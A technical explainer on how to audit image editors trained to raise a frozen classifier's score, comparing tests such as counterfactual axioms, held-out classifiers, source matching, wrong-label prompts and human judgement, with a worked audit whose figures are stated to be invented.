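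Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a gain came from restoration, adversarial change or substitution, but counting the answers that the editor corrected and spoiled can narrow down the cause. If accuracy on 100 photographs rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the editor may have corrected 12 of the classifier's wrong answers and spoiled 2 right ones, or corrected 40 and spoiled 30. Spoiling 30 of the 45 right answers would suggest that the editor redraws many of the animals according to its own guess. The count doesn't detect an editor that receives the label and substitutes the right animal every time, because that editor spoils almost no answers.

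### Three axioms for counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a subject would have looked if one attribute had been different. No photograph of that alternative exists to compare it with, so researchers test whether the editor obeys rules that any correct one must satisfy. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, took three such rules from the mathematics of causal models. Let F(x, a, b) be the editor's output when source x has attribute a and the user asks for b. The rules are:

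- Composition: F(x, a, a) = x. Asking for the attribute that the source already has should change nothing. The measure is the distance between x and the output, after one pass or several.
- Effectiveness: the output of F(x, a, b) should have attribute b. The measure is how often a classifier finds b in it.
- Reversibility: F(F(x, a, b), b, a) = x. Undoing a change should bring back the source, as in the test that Xia and colleagues ran on smiles. The measure is again a distance from x.

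Monteiro and colleagues tried these measures on coloured handwritten digits, asking each editor to change the digit and keep the colour. Most of their editors were variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder turns the picture into a short code and a decoder draws a new picture from the code and the requested attributes. Another was a GAN, a generator trained to make pictures that a second network classifies as real. They also included two deliberately bad editors, one of which returned the source image unchanged. The other was a VAE without its encoder, which drew the requested digit in the requested colour from a random code and never received the source image.

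| Editor | Composition distance | Digit accuracy (%) | Colour error (%) | Reversibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0.00 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| VAE without the source | 19.04 | 97.1 | 1.3 | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3 | 1.6 | 9.22 |
| VAE trained on digits whose colour depended on the digit | 9.20 | 97.1 | 10.7 | 11.42 |

The copy has perfect composition and reversibility, and only its digit accuracy, which is about chance level, shows that it is useless. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argues against relying on the axioms to rank models because a useless model can have the best result on two of the three. The VAE without the source, by contrast, has digit accuracy within 2 points of the full VAE's, and only the distances show that it has lost the source's handwriting.

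The last row shows off-target change. That VAE was trained on digits whose colour was correlated with their shape, so when it changed a digit it also changed the colour. Its colour error was eight times that of the ordinary VAE, while its digit accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

Repeating the null request reveals losses that are easy to miss after one pass. After ten passes, the ordinary VAE's distance from the source had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, close to the 19.04 of the editor that never received the source. Monteiro and colleagues also found a trade-off between composition and effectiveness on photographs of faces. They used a larger VAE with 42 layers of code, which could take all or only some of them from the source. Taking 8 layers instead of all 42 raised the effectiveness score for smiles from 0.85 to 0.93 out of 1, but it also raised the composition distance from 3.7 to 20.9.

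Reversibility is the least reliable of the three measures. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues left it out of *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) because some changes can't be undone. An editor that removes a man's beard and then adds one back has no legitimate way to recover the original beard's shape. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a different extension, which checks that making several changes one after another gives the same result as making them all at once.

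These measures suit requested changes better than restoration. In restoration, the source already contains the requested class, so composition, taken literally, rules out any improvement. Composition is still useful on photographs that are already clear, because a restorer should return a sharp photograph of a frog almost unchanged, while an editor that substitutes content would probably replace that frog too.

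Later work has applied the tests to newer editors. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses effectiveness and null requests on a text-to-image diffusion model. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, report better results than existing methods on three sets of X-rays. They also use their edits to detect and reduce another classifier's reliance on shortcuts, which tests in practice whether the edits change what they should.

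### A classifier the editor never trained against

An edit's measured effectiveness depends on the classifier used to measure it. If the frozen classifier used for the reward also scores the edit, an invisible pattern can get the highest score. A held-out classifier usually reveals this, as several did for edits guided by ConvNeXt without a robust classifier.

Chang and colleagues, who developed the trajectory method, made a similar check on edits that gave a picture the style of a reference painting. The reward measured how closely statistics of the edited picture's features in a vision network matched the painting's. Gradient ascent on the pixels reduced the mismatch from 12.2 to 4.9, and the trajectory method reduced it to 5.0. But similarity to the painting measured with DINO, a network not used in the reward, rose from 0.12 to only 0.20 with gradient ascent, compared with 0.25 with the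 trajectory method.

HVAE, the generator in the earlier comparison on X-rays, is the closest counterpart in the counterfactual literature to a classifier-trained editor. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes how the researchers trained a predictor for each attribute, then froze the predictors and adjusted the generator until the predictors detected the requested values in its images. Evaluating such a generator fairly requires separately trained predictors.

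Even a fair score for the requested attribute would miss side effects like those Xia and colleagues found with HVAE. A later variant, HVAE-soft, reduced these side effects but still raised the AUC for the other attributes by 5.7 points when asked to change the patient's sex.

A held-out classifier may also share the frozen classifier's mistakes. Monteiro and colleagues trained digit classifiers on pictures in which each digit nearly always had the same colour. When colour was unrelated to the digit, these classifiers were 90.7 per cent accurate, compared with 99.2 per cent for classifiers trained on unbiased pictures. Rebalancing the biased training set raised accuracy to 96.7 per cent. The ranking of the editors hardly changed, which is reassuring, but two classifiers that both learned to associate boats with water would both reward an editor for adding water to the driveway. A held-out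 classifier should therefore differ from the frozen one in its training data as well as its design.

Content substitution passes this test however many classifiers take part, provided that the substitute is convincing.

### Similarity to the source

Measuring the distance between source and edit can expose substitution, but some distance measures are poor at detecting changes in a picture's content. Melistas and colleagues asked three kinds of generator to leave photographs of faces unchanged. By average pixel difference, a GAN stayed closest to the source, at 115 compared with 129 for HVAE, although it had visibly altered people's features and backgrounds. By LPIPS, HVAE was closer than the GAN, at 0.06 compared with 0.29. After ten passes, the LPIPS distances were 0.20 for HVAE and 0.46 for the GAN.

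Measures of realism don't show whether an edit preserved the source image. FID, for example, compares two collections of pictures as wholes. On a harder version of the face test, Melistas and colleagues found that the GAN had a better FID than HVAE (27.9 versus 35.7, where lower is better), even though the GAN had failed to preserve identity and background.

Minimality is supposed to show whether an edit changed only what it had to. An edit scores well if it moves the image away from the original class, but no further than real images of the new class. In the same test, the three generators scored between 0.299 and 0.305, so the measure barely separated them, even though HVAE's LPIPS after a null request was less than half that of the other two.

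Adversarial changes are too small to stand out in LPIPS scores, but comparing LPIPS with a second measure of similarity can reveal them. When Chang and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise CLIP's score for descriptions of faces, the average LPIPS distance from the source was only 0.125, while CLIP similarity between source and edit fell to 0.67. In their preference test, where the reward came from another network, gradient ascent produced a slightly larger LPIPS distance, but CLIP similarity stayed at 0.92. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different pictures. Still, it suggests measuring similarity with both the frozen classifier's features and an unrelated network. If similarity changes greatly by the classifier's features but hardly at all by the other network, the editor has probably found a weakness in the classifier.

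Any distance also needs a baseline, such as how much the untuned editor drifts when asked to change nothing, which *NoOp-Bench* measures. An overall distance averages away small off-target changes. Separate attribute scores, like those Zhou used for X-rays, catch these changes better.

### Matching each edit to its source

A murky photograph may need a large change to become clear, so a faithful restoration can have a high LPIPS. It should still resemble its own source more than it resembles other photographs, and a matching test measures this directly:

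1. Collect photographs with many examples of each class, and edit all of them.
2. Use a network that took no part in the training to turn every source and every edit into an embedding.
3. For each edit, rank all the sources by similarity.
4. Record how often the true source comes first.

With 20 candidates, edits from an editor that ignores its source would be matched to the correct source 5 per cent of the time by chance. The candidates should all belong to the same class. Otherwise an edit that preserves only the class can beat chance, because a picture of any frog is more similar to photographs of frogs than of spiders.

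The test should also be run on lightly compressed copies of the source images to find the highest rate one could reasonably expect. That rate may be below 100% because two photographs taken a second apart may be indistinguishable even before editing, and the network may perform poorly on murky pictures in general.

Matching detects when an editor has replaced the whole picture, but it misses adversarial changes and most off-target ones because they don't make the picture look like a different photograph. It also gives a perfect result to a copy of the source. It can miss a new frog on the original leaf, since the leaf is enough to identify the source. Cropping both pictures to the animal before comparing them fixes this, but someone must then locate the animal in the source.

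### Putting the wrong label in the prompt

If an editor receives the label, a tester can supply a false label and keep everything else the same, including the random noise. For example, the editor gets the same frog photograph twice, once with the prompt "a clear photo of a frog" and once with "a clear photo of a mantis". If the frozen classifier labels nearly every photograph edited with the false prompt "mantis", the prompt determines the label. If it still labels them "frog" about as often as it did with the correct prompt, the evidence comes from the photograph.

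Comparing the two edits directly is a more sensitive test than comparing the classifier's outputs. The label should not affect which edits are likely, according to the definition of label leakage adapted from Oosterhuis and colleagues. The two edits should therefore be identical if the noise is identical. An editor that smooths away a frog's warts under one prompt but keeps them under the other would fail this test, even if the classifier's output stayed the same.

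The same measurement has the opposite meaning when an editor is asked to make a change. Monteiro and colleagues define effectiveness as the rate at which the output follows a label that differs from the source's, and a high rate is a success. The digit editor that copied its source followed the requested digit only 10.5 per cent of the time. That is a failure for an editor asked to change the digit, but roughly what one would want from a restorer given a wrong label.

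The test has to replace the true label with a false one everywhere the editing process uses it. With classifier guidance, the editor raises the false class's logit instead of the true class's. If a researcher keeps the best of ten edits by the true class's score, the test selects by the false class's score instead. The test can't detect substitutions by an editor that doesn't use the label. It also can't distinguish an edit that draws a mantis from one that adds an invisible pattern the classifier labels "mantis". Telling those apart requires a held-out classifier or a person.

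### Removing the source

The complementary test keeps the frog label in the prompt but replaces the photograph with a grey square or an unrelated picture. If the frog score is as high as it is for real frog photographs, the editor can get a high reward without using the source image.

Two published controls on generators come close to such a test. Without the source, Monteiro and colleagues' VAE lost less than 2 points of digit accuracy. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* includes random samples that use none of the source's information, with similar results for digits. One version of HVAE drew the right digit in 99.2 per cent of cases with the source and 98.0 per cent without it. In both cases, one can hardly tell from a classifier's accuracy whether the generator used the source.

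A high score on an edited grey square shows that the editor can invent an object, but it may not do so with ordinary photographs. It might faithfully sharpen visible frogs and invent one only when none is visible. Its response to a grey square may also be untypical, because the square is unlike anything in its training data. Photographs of foliage without animals are a fairer test, and they also work for editors that aren't given the label. If the frozen classifier confidently detects an animal in 5 per cent of these photographs before editing and in 60 per cent afterwards, the editor is inserting animals.

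The test assumes that the source image contains information that the label does not. Monteiro and colleagues also used computer-drawn scenes that were fully determined by six attributes, such as the colour and shape of an object. A generator could reproduce these scenes from those attributes alone, so ignoring the source did not make its output worse.

Tests using source matching, wrong labels or missing sources don't seem to be established for editors trained against a frozen classifier. Astrom and colleagues report none of the three, although their ORACLE editor would have been ideal for them. Some studies may have run these tests under other names. Researchers have more often used the other tests, which compare accuracy before and after restoration, try classifiers that weren't used in training, or measure distance from a source or a clean original.

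### Asking people

People can judge things that no automatic measure captures well, such as whether two pictures show the same individual. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study rated edits for quality, how well they met their goals, and how faithful they were to the source. Gradient ascent had achieved the highest reward in all four tasks, but participants gave it the lowest rating for meeting the goal, 2.75 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the trajectory method. They rated gradient ascent higher for faithfulness, at 3.37, than for meeting the goal. This pattern would be expected if the changes were adversarial, since such changes raise the score while largely preserving the source and making the requested change hard to see.

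When the task is restoration, judges shouldn't know the label, because someone who expects a frog is more likely to see one in a brown smudge. One group can name the animal from the source alone and another from the edit alone. A third group can compare the two pictures side by side, say whether they show the same animal in the same posture, and mark anything in the edit that isn't in the source. The third group matters most if the editor received the label, since the second group will easily name a well-drawn animal even if it replaced the one in the source.

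Human judgement also has limits. A small invented detail in an animal photograph may be as hard to spot as the errors planted in brain scans, which experts missed. When the source image is too murky for anyone to see the frog, people can't tell whether the edit shows the right one.

### Which test catches which failure

The table covers the three routes to a higher score and copying the source.

| Test | Adversarial change | Off-target change | Content substitution | Copying the source |
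|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the unedited image | no | no | only if the substitute is often the wrong class | yes, accuracy doesn't rise |
| Held-out classifier | usually | only if it doesn't rely on the same cue | no, if the substitute is convincing | yes, accuracy doesn't rise |
| Similarity to the source | rarely | if the change is large | usually | no, the result is perfect |
| Matching edits to sources | no | rarely | yes, if little of the source survives | no, the result is perfect |
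| Wrong label in the prompt | if the editor receives the label | if the editor receives the label | if the editor receives the label | no |
| Blank or unrelated source | sometimes | sometimes | usually | no |
| People who don't know the label | yes, if they see no change that explains the score | usually | usually | yes, nothing looks clearer |

A useful audit includes at least one test that a copy of the source image fails and one that an image with substituted content fails. Accuracy on a held-out classifier and the matching rate, respectively, work well together for this.

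### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has 1,000 photographs of camouflaged animals, 20 from each of 50 classes. The frozen classifier classifies 45 per cent of the photographs correctly before they are edited. The editor's prompt includes the class name.

With the true labels, the classifier recognises 98 per cent of the edits. This result doesn't show whether the evidence behind the classifier's decisions came from the photographs, the prompts or an invisible pattern.

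The auditor then puts a randomly chosen wrong class name in the prompt for each photograph. The classifier assigns 96 per cent of the edits to the class named in the prompt. It would do so for only about 1 per cent of the unedited photographs, because it misclassifies 55 per cent of them and those errors are spread over 49 other classes. The classifier can therefore have assigned at most 40 of the 1,000 edits to the photograph's true class when the prompt named a different one.

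An editor that left each photograph intact and added a faint pattern for the class named in the prompt would also produce these two results. The matching test is evidence against this explanation. For each edit made with a true label, a separate network picks the most similar of all 1,000 sources, and it picks the correct one for 5 per cent of the edits. If the editor had only added a faint pattern, most edits would have been matched to their own sources.

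An edit that shows the right class narrows the choice to 20 photographs, and a random pick among those is right 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a random pick among all the photographs. Since the network was also right 5 per cent of the time, the edits seem to preserve the class and nothing else that it can detect. With 1,000 edits, the sampling error is about 1.4 points in either direction (two standard errors), so a few faithful edits could have gone undetected.

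The table compares this editor with a faithful one, whose figures are also invented.

| Result (per cent) | Audited editor | Faithful editor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with true labels | 98 | 62 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 96 | 3 |
| Correct answers despite a wrong label | at most 4 | 58 |
| Edits matched to their source | 5 | 94 |

The faithful editor scores lower with true labels because some photographs don't contain enough evidence to identify the animal. It loses a few correct answers when given a wrong label, perhaps because it uses the label to decide which parts of the picture to bring out. Its matching rate is below 100 because some sources are nearly identical.

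An editor could also raise accuracy from 45 to 62 per cent, ignore wrong labels and leave the picture easy to match by working out the class from the photograph and adding an invisible pattern for that class. The auditor should therefore repeat the first test with a held-out classifier. If that classifier recognises 47 per cent of the unedited photographs and 61 per cent of the edits, the improvement is probably visible in the pictures. If it still recognises only 47 per cent after editing, the gain is limited to the classifier that supplied the reward.
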